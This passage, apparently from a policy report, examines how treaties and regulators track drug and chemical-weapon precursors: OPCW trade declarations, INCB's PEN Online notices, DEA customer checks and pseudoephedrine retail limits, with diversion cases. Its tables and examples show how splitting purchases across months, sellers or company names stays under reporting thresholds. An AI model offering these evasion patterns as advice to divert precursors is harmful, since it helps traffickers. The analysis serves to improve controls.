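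The comparison also misses diversions that happen after import, because matching declarations show only that the chemical reached the country it was meant for. A chemical that leaves one country and never reaches the other should produce a gap between the two figures. But if the importer receives the chemical and declares it honestly, and somebody then sells it to a weapons programme, the figures still agree.

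Mismatches also take a long time to detect. A shipment made in January 2023 belonged in a declaration due at the end of March 2024, so the two governments' declarations could first be compared about fourteen months after the shipment, or later if either government was late. For drug precursors, governments use advance notice, which lets them ask questions before the cargo leaves.

### Twenty years of remedies

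Member states have long known about the problem. In 2002 they agreed that national totals should include trade by every person and company, which is the rule that country A breaks in the example. In 2008 they defined "import" and "export" in a decision quoted in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by the OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar. Both words refer to the physical movement of a chemical between the territories of two states, excluding transit. If a trader in Switzerland sells a cargo that travels from India to Kenya, the declarations should therefore record India and Kenya.

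To correct an error, officials pick its cause from a list on the reply form and enter the corrected quantity. For common errors, completing the form also gives the OPCW permission to amend the state's declaration, which saves a round of correspondence.

Other efforts have concentrated on customs officers, who see the cargo. The OPCW and the World Customs Organization signed a cooperation agreement in January 2017 and have trained officers together. They also have a project to help customs authorities identify the most traded scheduled chemicals through the Harmonized System, the international set of codes for traded goods. In 2022, member states discussed a prototype based on a distributed ledger, a record of which several parties hold synchronised copies. Discrepancies were on the agenda again when national officials met in The Hague in November 2024, and 16 states attended a separate meeting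 on identifying and resolving them, according to OPCW (2025).

The 2023 rate was still within a percentage point of the 2019 rate. The Stimson Center described the rates in earlier years as consistent with the 2019 figure.

Import and export declarations fail to match partly because a match requires two governments to be right about the same transfer. If each government is right with the same probability, independently of the other, then a match rate of 30 percent means that each is right about 55 percent of the time. Raising that to 65 percent would be a considerable achievement for both governments, yet only 42 percent of transfers would match. For 90 percent to match, each would have to be right about 95 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and some mismatches come from two correct declarations, but the calculation shows why a country can improve its own reporting and see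 little change in its mismatches.

The remedies also don't change national law. Rautenbach and Kumar point out that the OPCW's guidelines set out how states should report their trade data, but not how they should collect it from companies. Many states lack the legislation to collect it properly, and a trader who has no legal duty to report a sale probably won't. By July 2025, 130 of the 193 member states had laws covering all of the "initial measures", the minimum that the OPCW considers necessary, which include reporting on transfers. Another 36 covered some of them, and 27 covered none or had not reported, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

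The reply form corrects last year's figure but doesn't change how the government will calculate the next one. A state that applies the threshold to each company can correct its declaration every summer and still repeat the mistake the following March. The wording of the OPCW's annual reports suggests that it counts discrepancies when it first compares the declarations. If so, resolving every discrepancy afterwards would not change the published rate.

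The most promising change would be to give each shipment a reference number that both governments use, and to compare individual shipments instead of annual totals. Shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next would no longer create mismatches, and officials could trace a missing import to a particular cargo. The change would also require much more paperwork for chemicals used in ordinary products such as shampoo, and it would still miss shipments that governments do not know about.

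### Sales to states outside the treaty

The comparison works only between member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the treaty, so they file no declarations to compare with an exporter's figure. The treaty relies instead on bans and certificates for trade with these states.

Member states may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. Since 29 April 2000, three years after it took effect, the treaty has also barred them from importing Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members or exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to them. Consumer goods in retail packaging and some products with low concentrations are exempt.

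Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-members, but the exporting state must first obtain an end-use certificate from the government of the receiving state. The certificate has to state:

- that the chemicals will serve only purposes the treaty allows;
- that nobody will transfer them onward;
- their types and quantities;
- what the end users will do with them;
- the end users' names and addresses.

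Seven member states declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members in 2023. The end-use certificate required for such exports is more informative than a national total because it names the user. But it is a promise from a government that has not accepted OPCW inspections, so the exporting state has to decide for itself whether to believe it.

### Belgian isopropanol in Syria

Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies exported isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant, to Syria without licences. European Union sanctions required a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria because it could be used in chemical weapons. A court in Antwerp convicted the companies in 2019.

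Comparing declarations could not have revealed these shipments from Belgium to Syria. Isopropanol is on none of the treaty's three schedules, so neither country had to declare the trade to the OPCW. A large isopropanol plant would belong in the fourth class of declared facilities, which includes aspirin factories, but states don't declare trade for that class. The rules for non-members didn't apply either, because Syria was already a member.

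Adding isopropanol to Schedule 3 would have been of limited help. Suppose the companies had shipped 100 tonnes in a year. Exporters who had not applied for a licence might not have reported the sale to the Belgian authorities, and the Syrian figure would have come from the Assad government, whose declaration of its chemical weapons was false. If both governments had declared 100 tonnes, or neither had declared anything, the figures would have matched. A discrepancy would have appeared only if one government had reported the trade and the other had not, and there were roughly 600 other discrepancies that year.

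The licence requirement specifically covered isopropanol exports to Syria, and the seller had to meet it before the goods left Belgium. It did not stop these shipments, but it let prosecutors ask the court simply whether the companies had a licence.

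## PEN Online: warning the importing country before a precursor is shipped

If the Belgian companies had applied for licences, Belgian officials would have had to judge a customer in Syria from a distance. The importing country's government can usually judge a customer better, because it can check whether the customer exists and holds a permit. The exception is when that government is itself a suspect, as in Syria. The 1988 Convention on drug trafficking therefore lets an importing country ask for a warning before a precursor leaves the exporting country.

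Under article 12, paragraph 10(a), a government may formally request these warnings, called pre-export notifications, and exporting countries must then send them. The treaty's duty covers Table I chemicals, but governments can also ask for notices about those in Table II. By November 2024, 122 governments had made a request, and the two tables together listed 51 chemicals, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025). Other paragraphs of article 12 require states to monitor manufacture and distribution at home, have companies report suspicious orders, and tell INCB each year what they have seized.

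Since March 2006, governments have exchanged the notices through PEN Online, a platform that INCB runs. Only the national authorities responsible for precursors can use it. They had sent about 500,000 notices by July 2025, at a rate of 30,000 to 35,000 a year, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical industry.

### From application to answer

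Suppose a medicine maker in Kenya orders 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also a precursor of methamphetamine, from a company in India. The company applies to the Indian authority for permission to export it. An official enters the names and addresses of the exporter and importer into PEN Online, along with the chemical, the quantity, the expected dispatch date and the point of entry. The official also sets a date by which Kenya should reply.

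An official in Kenya opens the notice and checks whether the authority issued this company an import permit and whether 500 kilograms is a believable amount for it. If everything is in order, the official can confirm this or let the deadline pass. If something is wrong, the official enters an objection, and India should hold the goods while the two governments investigate.

In May 2024, Kenya objected to a 500-kilogram shipment of pseudoephedrine after India gave notice of it, because the importer had no permit. The Indian authorities opened an investigation. For 2023, India also reported eight stopped shipments of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, totaling more than two tons. Two of them, nearly a ton together, were bound for Yemen with import permits issued by the wrong office.

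### When nobody answers

The treaty requires the exporting country to notify the importing country, but not to get its consent. If the importing country doesn't reply, the exporting country decides whether to allow the shipment. European Union law, for example, gives the importing country 15 working days to reply. After that, the exporting country may authorise the shipment unless it has received a warning that the chemical may be meant for making drugs.

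In practice, then, a lack of reply usually counts as approval. An official may have checked the order and found nothing wrong, or may never have opened the notice. INCB told the industry that importing authorities had viewed 85 percent of all notices by July 2025, which leaves about 75,000 unopened. Someone can view a notice in a few seconds without checking the order.

The problem is worst in Africa, where some authorities with access to the system rarely or never look at their notices. INCB also named 21 countries in Africa and Oceania that it wanted to register for and use PEN Online. In March 2026, the United States complained to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs that too few governments had asked for notices at all, according to meeting notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). The United States added that 27 states had sent no information on precursors for more than ten years.

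A government can reverse the default and hold a shipment until someone answers. China does this by requiring a letter of non-objection before certain chemicals can be exported to certain countries, and in May 2024 it added 24 chemicals to that list. In November 2025 it also began requiring special licences for exports of specific precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to China Daily's *China tightens precursor chemical exports to US, Mexico, Canada* (2025).

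Requiring a positive answer before every shipment would delay honest buyers in countries with slow ministries. A hospital supplier could wait months for an ingredient because nobody at the ministry had logged in, so it makes sense to require a positive answer only for the riskiest chemicals and destinations.

### How many shipments governments stop

In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices. Importing governments objected to about 2,750 of them, or 8 percent, up from 5 percent the year before.

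Most of the objections were administrative. When governments found no evidence of a crime, they usually let the shipment go ahead later. The total therefore includes both missing paperwork and attempted diversions, and the increase could mean more traffickers, more careful officials or more paperwork errors.

There is no good count of the diversions among them. Only nine governments gave INCB any information about stopped shipments on their annual forms for 2023, and most of those shipments also had administrative problems. INCB knew of other shipments that governments had stopped because of evidence of diversion but had not reported on the form.

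The number of planned shipments stayed about the same in 2025, at more than 34,000, according to UN News (2026). UN News also reports that more than 190 countries and territories cooperate through the platform, while INCB counted registered users in 170 that July. The larger figure may include places that appeared in notices only as destinations.

### Three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone

In March 2025, governments prevented the diversion of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs had voted to control a year earlier.

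The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the main official account of the case, credits PEN Online but doesn't name the exporter or importer or explain why officials became suspicious. The case is good evidence that a notice can stop a large diversion, but other governments can't learn from it what to look for.

INCB told the Commission in March 2026 that the three tons in the shipment could have made up to 1.6 billion fatal doses of fentanyl, according to CND Blog. The UN gave a range of 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, or 700 million to 1.6 billion doses. Both ends of the range work out to about two milligrams per dose.

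The 1.6 billion figure is therefore based on the highest estimate of how much fentanyl the chemical would yield. It is also based on the assumptions that two milligrams would be fatal for everyone, although people who use opioids regularly can tolerate more, and that none of the drug would have been seized or wasted. Even the lower figure is a poor guide to how many lives the stopped shipment saved, because that depends on whether the traffickers could buy another three tons elsewhere.

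### A forged permit from Libya

A failure from the year before is more instructive because INCB described it in detail. In early January 2024, France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both as raw material.

Neither the exporter nor the importer seemed to have traded in these chemicals before, and the quantities were large. Other countries had also recently reported suspicious shipments of pseudoephedrine to Libya. These clues led to inquiries, and the Libyan authorities found that someone had forged the import permit. They objected in PEN Online before the deadline France had set.

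By then the goods had gone, because the French authorities had released them after receiving an email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was legitimate. The shipment never reached Libya, which had no legitimate need for either chemical in raw form. There was no record of the goods leaving the European Union, and INCB believes they were diverted there.

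France sent the notice, the clues prompted questions, and Libya answered correctly and on time, but the French authorities made the mistake of accepting an answer from outside the platform. A rule that only a reply in PEN Online counts, with nothing released before the deadline, would have stopped this shipment in exchange for a short delay.

That rule wouldn't help if the importing authority were corrupt, or if a real company with a genuine permit intended to resell the chemical. PEN Online can show whether the paperwork is genuine, but the importing authority still has to find out what the customer will do with the chemical.

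### Diversion that never crosses a border

PEN Online covers only international trade, so a trafficker who buys from a domestic manufacturer doesn't trigger a notice. Most of the seized potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, came from within the country where police or customs found it.

A common market makes this possible over a larger area, because sales between member states don't count as international trade. A trafficker can buy a precursor in one EU country and drive it to another without anyone sending a notice.

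Medicines are another gap. The treaty doesn't control tablets and capsules that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, and governments don't send notices for them systematically. In a 2023 case, a company in northern India made 3.96 million capsules bound for South Sudan, each supposedly containing 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. Chemists tested samples and found no pseudoephedrine. The authorities arrested the company's director on charges of leaving 475 kilograms of pseudoephedrine out of the medicine and diverting it, almost exactly the amount the capsules should have contained.

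If India had sent a notice for those capsules, South Sudan could have checked the importer, the number of capsules and the shipping date, and even counted the boxes at the port, without finding anything wrong. The pseudoephedrine had disappeared at the factory, and only a laboratory test of the capsules or an audit of the manufacturer's stock would have revealed that.

### Unlisted chemicals and reports of incidents

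INCB runs two companion systems. One of them, PEN Online Light, launched in October 2022 and lets governments send notices about chemicals not listed in either table of the 1988 Convention. The notices are voluntary, and agencies other than the official precursor authority can use the system.

By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had sent almost 1,700 of these notices to 66 importing countries and territories. By July 2025 the total was 2,400. Importing governments had objected to about 13 percent of the notices by November 2024, a higher rate than in the main system. Most objections concerned three chemicals. Two of them, caustic soda and acetic acid, are also among the chemicals that exporters send the most notices about.

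In 2024 PEN Online Light tracked just over 700 shipments weighing more than 136,000 tons, compared with 32,000 tons in the main system, although the main system also covered far more of the liquids measured in litres. Chemicals like caustic soda have so many ordinary uses that requiring a notice for every shipment would overwhelm the importing authorities. PEN Online Light avoids that burden by being voluntary, but this also means exporting countries can ignore it.

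The Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), launched in 2012, is for goods that have already attracted suspicion. If customs officers find an unfamiliar chemical in a parcel, they can post the details so that police in other countries can look for the same companies or methods. More than 700 people at 325 agencies used PICS in 2024. They reported over 500 incidents in a year, more than 230 of them at airports, post offices and parcel centres.

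The incidents involved 147 substances, only 18 of them under international control. PICS has given early warning of chemicals that governments later listed. Before a chemical is listed, investigators can use PICS to trace a drum of it back to the supplier, but only after someone has found and seized the drum.

### Who adds up the shipments

A trafficker can split an order among exporters in several countries so that each country's authority sees only a modest sale. For ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other stimulant precursors, INCB adds up the planned shipments to each importing country and compares the total with that government's estimate of the country's legitimate annual import needs. INCB has asked authorities in several countries to explain planned shipments that came close to their estimates or exceeded them.

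This yardstick applies to a country as a whole and sets no limit for an individual importer. In a hypothetical example, a country needs 800 kilograms of pseudoephedrine a year, and its only importers are companies X and Y, both owned by a local trafficker. Company X orders 300 kilograms from India and 300 from Germany, and company Y orders 300 from China.

| Who adds up | What they count | Largest total |
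|---|---|---|
| One exporting authority | Its own country's sales | 300 kg |
| Importing authority, by company | Every notice that names the company | 600 kg |
| Importing authority, by owner | Every notice that names one of the owner's companies | 900 kg |
| INCB, by country | Every notice for the country | 900 kg, against a need of 800 kg |

INCB's total exceeds the country's need even though INCB may know nothing about who owns X and Y. Adding up orders by country is useful because the trafficker can't lower the total by setting up a third company. But the total doesn't identify the trafficker. If honest importers also operated there, one of them might well have placed the order that pushed the country over 800 kilograms.

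The method also depends on accurate estimates. INCB found that several countries' estimates far exceeded their imports, and more than 45 countries and territories had not kept theirs up to date, some for over ten years.

INCB thinks orders from a suspect Romanian company may explain why the country's stated requirement for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight in 2022. In 2023 police in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine using medicines the company supplied. Romania then cut its requirement to zero. If the company's orders did cause the increase, the diverted ephedrine would have passed a check against the national requirement as legitimate demand.

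The importing country's authority is best placed to total each company's orders, because it issues the permits and, if it has asked for them, receives notices from every exporting country. To total orders by owner, it also needs a register of who owns each importer. INCB runs the platform on which all the notices arrive, so it could do the same across importing countries and catch a buyer who spreads orders over companies in several of them.

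That would take staff and money that INCB may not have. According to CND Blog, INCB told the Commission in March 2026 that a cash shortage had prevented it from printing its precursors report. Exporting authorities could do some of the work if they could see one another's notices, but chemical companies might object to showing foreign officials who else supplied their customers.

### Before shipment or a year later

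The OPCW begins comparing annual trade declarations more than a year after some shipments have arrived. A PEN Online notice names the exporter and importer before the goods leave the exporting country, so the importing country can still stop the shipment by objecting.

An objection is also stronger evidence of diversion than a mismatch between annual declarations. The earlier example used an invented rate of one diversion per thousand shipments. About 8 percent of notices draw an objection. If every diversion drew one, which is a generous assumption, an objection would raise the chance that a shipment is a diversion from 0.1 percent to about 1.2 percent. A mismatch raised it to only 0.14 percent.

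Governments also seem to find it easier to answer a question about one shipment than to fill in a yearly form. Only 81 of the 191 states party to the 1988 Convention had sent INCB their annual precursor data for 2023 by the deadline. Libya had sent none for at least ten years, yet its officials spotted the forged permit and replied to France in time.

But a notice records only what a company plans to do. Goods can disappear after both governments have approved the shipment, and comparing trade figures later can sometimes reveal this. It probably wouldn't have revealed the Libyan case, because there was no record of the goods leaving the European Union. France would have had no export to declare and Libya no import, so their figures would have agreed.

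A confirmation of arrival would close that gap. If the importing authority had to mark each notice when the goods came in, an unmarked notice would reveal a missing ton of ephedrine within weeks. The authorities would still have to find it, but they could start looking while the evidence was recent.

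## Chemical distributors: knowing the customer and reporting suspicious orders

An official reading a pre-export notification sees little more than the customer's name and the size of the order. The company selling the chemical also knows who placed the order, how they want to pay and where it will be delivered. Governments therefore require chemical companies to identify their customers and report suspicious orders.

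In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces these duties under a law that Congress passed in 1988 and has tightened since. The law covers two lists of chemicals. List I has 42 entries, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and List II has 11 common industrial chemicals, such as acetone and sulfuric acid.

### Registration and proof of identity

Anyone who makes, distributes, imports or exports a List I chemical must register with DEA every year, separately for each place of business, and name each chemical. Each registration costs $3,699 for a manufacturer and $1,850 for a distributor, importer or exporter, according to eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, Importers and Exporters of List I Chemicals* (2026).

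Registration matters mainly because DEA can take it away. The company can ask for a hearing, where DEA has to prove its case. But DEA can suspend the registration immediately if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety.

A customer who only uses the chemical doesn't register, so the seller has to find out who the customer is. Under eCFR's *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* (2026), an individual or cash buyer must sign and show a driver's licence and one other form of identification. For a company, the seller has to verify that the business exists and that the person ordering works for it. The regulation suggests looking in the telephone directory or asking the local Chamber of Commerce. DEA's *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023), a notice to sellers, adds online searches, social media and checks of the business's location.

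The seller then records the parties, the date, the chemical, the quantity, the method of transfer and the identification shown, and keeps the record for two years.

Checking that a customer exists is worthwhile. In 1994, US customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized two shipments of ephedrine, 3.4 and 2.3 tonnes, addressed to firms in Mexico that did not exist, according to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*. A few phone calls might have revealed that the firms were fake. But such calls would not expose a real company that planned to resell its ephedrine to a drug laboratory.

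### Which orders to report

The reporting duty is aimed at such customers. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines*, a seller must report any transaction that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else that suggests the buyer will use the chemical illegally.

The law doesn't set a figure for an extraordinary quantity. Half a tonne of pseudoephedrine might be a normal order for a large medicine maker but far too much for a small one, so the seller has to know roughly how much each customer needs.

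The seller must report a suspicious order to the local DEA office as early as possible, preferably before completing the sale, and follow up in writing within 15 days. Reporting an order doesn't oblige the seller to refuse it, but if DEA has already given the seller a description of the buyer, the sale must wait for DEA's approval.

The reporting duty covers only "regulated transactions", which for a chemical with a threshold means transactions that reach the threshold, alone or added together. If a buyer stays below it, the seller has no formal duty to report suspicions or keep a record of the sale. In its notice, DEA goes further and tells registered companies to report any suspicious company or order. A seller who knowingly supplies a drug maker also commits a crime.

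### Adding up a calendar month

Under the aggregation rule for listed chemicals, a distributor adds up each customer's purchases over a calendar month. For domestic sales of potassium permanganate, the threshold is 55 kilograms. Suppose a water-treatment company buys 30 kilograms from a distributor on 5 March, 20 on 12 March and 10 on 26 March. The last order is the smallest, but it brings the month's total to 60 kilograms, so the distributor has to identify the customer and keep a record.

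To apply the rule, the distributor needs to keep a running tally of small sales that individually require no record. A seller with several branches must also have a system to detect customers who split their purchases between branches.

The table shows different ways to buy potassium permanganate.

| How the customer buys | Largest monthly total a seller counts | Reaches 55 kg? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kg in one order | 60 kg | Yes |
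| 30 kg on 5 March and 30 kg on 20 March | 60 kg | Yes |
| 30 kg from each of two branches of one seller in March | 60 kg, if the seller's system works | Yes |
| 30 kg on 31 March and 30 kg on 1 April | 30 kg | No |
| 30 kg from each of two unrelated sellers in March | 30 kg | No |
| 30 kg in each of two company names from one seller in March | 30 kg, unless the seller connects the names | No |
| 54 kg every month for a year | 54 kg | No |

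The customer in the last row ends the year with 648 kilograms and has never reached the threshold.

The rule is weaker still for a few solvents. The threshold for domestic sales of acetone, for example, is 50 gallons, but a customer's purchases over a month aren't added together. A customer could buy 49 gallons on each of 20 working days, 980 gallons in all, without triggering the duty. The regulation may leave out the monthly total because tracking every regular buyer of a common solvent would create a lot of paperwork.

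In foreign trade, splitting an order among suppliers can keep it under the reporting threshold when the sellers have to report, but not when the buyer does. DEA's *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions* tells an importer to add up everything it buys of one chemical in a month, from all its foreign suppliers. An exporter adds up only its own sales to each customer. If the threshold is one kilogram, a US importer that buys 400 grams from each of three foreign suppliers has to count 1.2 kilograms. If a foreign customer buys 400 grams from each of three US exporters, each exporter counts only 400 grams.

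Another solution is to remove the threshold, so that buyers can't split an order to stay below it. On List I, 22 of the 42 entries have no threshold, including ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and every entry from the 25th onwards. A sale of any size is a regulated transaction for these chemicals, although retail sales of cold medicine have separate limits. DEA changed its lists on 2 October 2025 and again on 3 April 2026. The last two entries on List I, propionyl chloride and P2P methyl glycidic acid, have no threshold.

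Removing the threshold would be impractical for acetone, and a customer could still make each order look modest by using two names, even if the seller recorded both orders.

### The European duty

European Union law, in Regulation 273/2004, requires companies to notify the authorities immediately of unusual orders or other circumstances suggesting that someone might divert a listed chemical. A second regulation imposes a similar duty for trade with countries outside the Union. (In December 2025 the European Commission proposed new precursor rules.)

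The European rules differ from the American ones in two useful ways. First, customers must declare in writing how they will use the more sensitive chemicals, which gives the seller something to compare with later orders. Second, where small quantities are exempt from this declaration, the limit applies to a whole year's purchases. For potassium permanganate it is 100 kilograms, so the customer who takes 54 kilograms a month would exceed it in the second month. Sellers must notify the authorities of suspicious orders even below the limit.

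The longer period does nothing about buyers with several suppliers, and the declaration is only the customer's word.

### One customer, four names

Clifton Pharmaceuticals, a tablet maker in western Pennsylvania, shows how a very large buyer can look ordinary to each of its suppliers. The company also traded as Nittany Pharmaceutical, Interglow Associates and Valley Run Pharmaceutical, according to DEA's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996).

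Several importers were declaring huge quantities of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder. DEA investigated and found that Clifton was the main customer of all of them. Clifton sold mostly to three mail-order firms in Florida and Kentucky, whose tablets police kept finding in illegal laboratories in California and other western states.

In May 1995 undercover agents bought 20 million pseudoephedrine tablets from Clifton for $180,000, or less than a cent each. They then searched the plant and seized 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

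Clifton's orders were far above any threshold, so it wasn't smurfing in the strict sense. An importer could see that Clifton was buying a lot of powder, but a tablet maker has an obvious reason to do that. DEA could compare all the importers' declarations and follow the tablets to the laboratories.

US rules now require importers and exporters to give DEA more of this information routinely. They have to name the next customer, state the quantity that customer will receive, and file a return declaration about the transaction, as DEA explained in a later rulemaking. For regular customers, they also have to describe the customer's business and give the number of transactions in the past year and, if they know it, the use of the chemical (eCFR).

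### The closures of 1995

Clifton was evidently one of two suppliers that DEA shut down that May. Together they appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, the economists Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used the closures as a natural experiment, a sudden change that researchers can study almost as if they had arranged it.

Drug prices, use and policing usually affect one another, which makes it hard to say what caused what. Here an abrupt cut in supply had a known cause, so the researchers could compare the drug market and the health and crime figures before and after it. They used data from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

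| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
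| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent. Drug arrests might fall only because policing changed, but that would not easily explain why hospital admissions, treatment and use fell at the same time.

The result for crime is disappointing, and the figures don't explain it. People who stopped using the drug may not have been committing many other crimes. Or a fall in crime among some users may have offset a rise among others who needed more money to pay the higher price.

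Other measures besides the closures also put pressure on supply. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels in the 18 months ending in 1995. The regulations implementing a 1993 law that introduced registration also took effect in August 1995. The timing of the price rise fits the closures well, but these measures may have deepened or prolonged the shortage.

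The seizures were probably less important than putting the suppliers out of business. DEA seized over 25 tonnes from three companies between May and December 1995. One manufacturer alone had bought about 191 tonnes between January 1994 and the end of May 1995, or roughly 11 tonnes a month, so the seized stock equalled little more than two months of that company's purchases.

The experiment is good evidence that a few careless or dishonest suppliers can have a large effect, and that removing them can reduce drug use for a while. It is weaker evidence for suspicious order reports, because DEA credits import declarations, investigation and an undercover purchase, and mentions no such reports. The effect might also have been much smaller if fifty companies had shared the trade, rather than two supplying half of it. By January 1996 DEA was already describing large diversions of pseudoephedrine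 tablets by other mail-order distributors.

### When the customer is real

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, owned its chemical dealer. It bought chemicals through its own businesses, including one called Hasegawa Chemical, and made the nerve agent sarin. The sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

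A supplier checking Hasegawa Chemical would have found a real company in the right line of business. Its large and varied orders might not have looked strange either, since dealers buy chemicals to resell. Asking who Hasegawa's own customers were would have been a better check. Aum could have invented some, but a supplier or an official could then have tried to call them.

Japan had no law aimed specifically at chemical weapons when the sect was buying, though parliament passed such laws within weeks of the subway attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force either. So the case isn't evidence that a reporting duty failed, but it does show that checking that a customer exists offers little protection against a group with the money and patience to set up a company.

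Using a respectable customer's account is cheaper than setting up a company. In May 2024 two men, one of them a salesman at the American supplier MilliporeSigma, pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme to buy biochemicals from MilliporeSigma and ship them to China with false export papers. The orders were falsely placed in the name of a laboratory at the University of Florida, which was a genuine customer.

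US rules for listed chemicals try to prevent this by requiring sellers to keep a list of each company customer's authorised purchasing agents and ship only on their orders. The Florida case was about fraud and export papers, not these rules. The check depends on honest staff, because a salesman with a share in the scheme can vouch for the wrong person. A seller could guard against this by having someone outside the sales department contact the customer, using contact details the salesman didn't supply.

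### Why a seller would bother

Critics of this system can point out that sellers are asked to act against their own interests, because a seller that asks awkward questions may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. Each seller also sees only its own orders.

In the early 1990s, some sellers did not want to know about their customers. Ephedrine tablets made up an estimated 80 percent of sales at Nationwide Purveyors, a mail-order firm in Pittsburgh, and DEA traced its tablets to laboratories across the country. Asking such a company to report suspicious orders would have meant asking it to report its main business. The firm's president went to prison for 20 years.

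The usual reply is that liability changes what sellers look for. DEA could prosecute companies that knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that their tablets would go to illegal laboratories. When pseudoephedrine sales boomed after the controls on ephedrine, DEA warned drug makers by letter that they could face fines and prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*.

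Legitimate companies did turn business away, and DEA credited their voluntary cooperation with keeping 11 shipments, totalling 15.5 tonnes, from suspect tablet makers and distributors. That is a meaningful amount, but it is less than a month and a half of purchases by the manufacturer that bought 191 tonnes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller would make $2,000 on an odd-looking order. There is a 10 percent chance that the buyer intends to divert it, and if the buyer does, a 2 percent chance that the authorities will trace it back to the seller. The seller's chance of punishment is then 1 in 500, so the fine has to exceed $1 million before refusing the order makes financial sense.

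Few fines for a single order are that high, but a distributor that loses its registration can lose its whole trade in List I chemicals. The 1993 law also let DEA deny or revoke a registration without proving criminal intent, which had been hard to prove because distributors routinely said they didn't know what their customers were doing. DEA later served the supplier Neil Labs with an immediate suspension order that effectively closed the company.

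Companies that might not think of themselves as sellers can also face penalties. In January 2024 the online marketplace eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle US Justice Department claims over pill presses sold on its site. The law on listed chemicals also covers these machines, and the department alleged that eBay had failed to verify buyers' identities, keep records and file reports. eBay denied wrongdoing.

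According to the department, hundreds of the people who bought pill presses on eBay had also bought moulds or dies for stamping counterfeit pills. A merchant who sold only the press would not have known about the die, but eBay had records of both sales. Sellers of AI chips also have due-diligence duties, and a company that supplies several resellers may likewise be able to notice combinations of purchases that no single reseller would see.

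A seller that fears punishment also needs a reason to report the problems it finds. In the Florida case, the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma after the company voluntarily disclosed the scheme and cooperated. If the company had expected the same punishment for disclosing the scheme as for being caught, its lawyers might well have advised it to stay silent.

The reply is right about established companies with a business to protect, but even a seller who fears liability can't see orders placed elsewhere. For imports, DEA receives declarations from different companies and can add them together, as it did with Clifton. For most domestic sales, the record stays in the seller's files for two years. If a customer buys 30 kilograms of potassium permanganate from each of two honest distributors, neither has to keep that record. An investigator would have to visit both and find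 their ordinary invoices to learn that the customer had bought 60 kilograms.

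## Pseudoephedrine logbooks and smurfing

Like those two distributors, a pharmacy that sells cold medicine sees only its own sales. Many American states have therefore connected pharmacies to a shared database that adds up each customer's purchases across shops and state lines. Methamphetamine makers responded by recruiting more people to buy the medicine for them.

### From bulk powder to the shop counter

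The US extended its pseudoephedrine controls to retail sales in stages, because methamphetamine makers kept switching to products the previous law didn't cover, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* The 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. Congress extended the controls to ephedrine tablets in 1993. A 1996 law tightened the rules on sales above 24 grams, and in 2000 Congress lowered the threshold to 9 grams, but both laws exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets that cold tablets often come in.

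That left ordinary cold remedies, which the Food and Drug Administration had allowed shops to sell without a prescription since 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to put them behind the counter and require photo identification and a log of every sale. More than 30 other states had passed laws of their own by November 2005, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). Congress then set a national minimum in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006. Its main rules for shops are:

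- A customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, however many purchases that takes.
- The shop must keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet.
- The customer must show government photo identification and sign a logbook, giving a name, address, date and time.
- The shop must record the product and quantity, keep the log for two years and let the police see it.

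The 30-day limit lets patients buy more pseudoephedrine than they need at the recommended dose. Mattson and Anderson (2013), in *Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee*, a report for the state's comptroller, calculated that a customer could buy 45 of the strongest tablets in 30 days, while the recommended dose is one a day.

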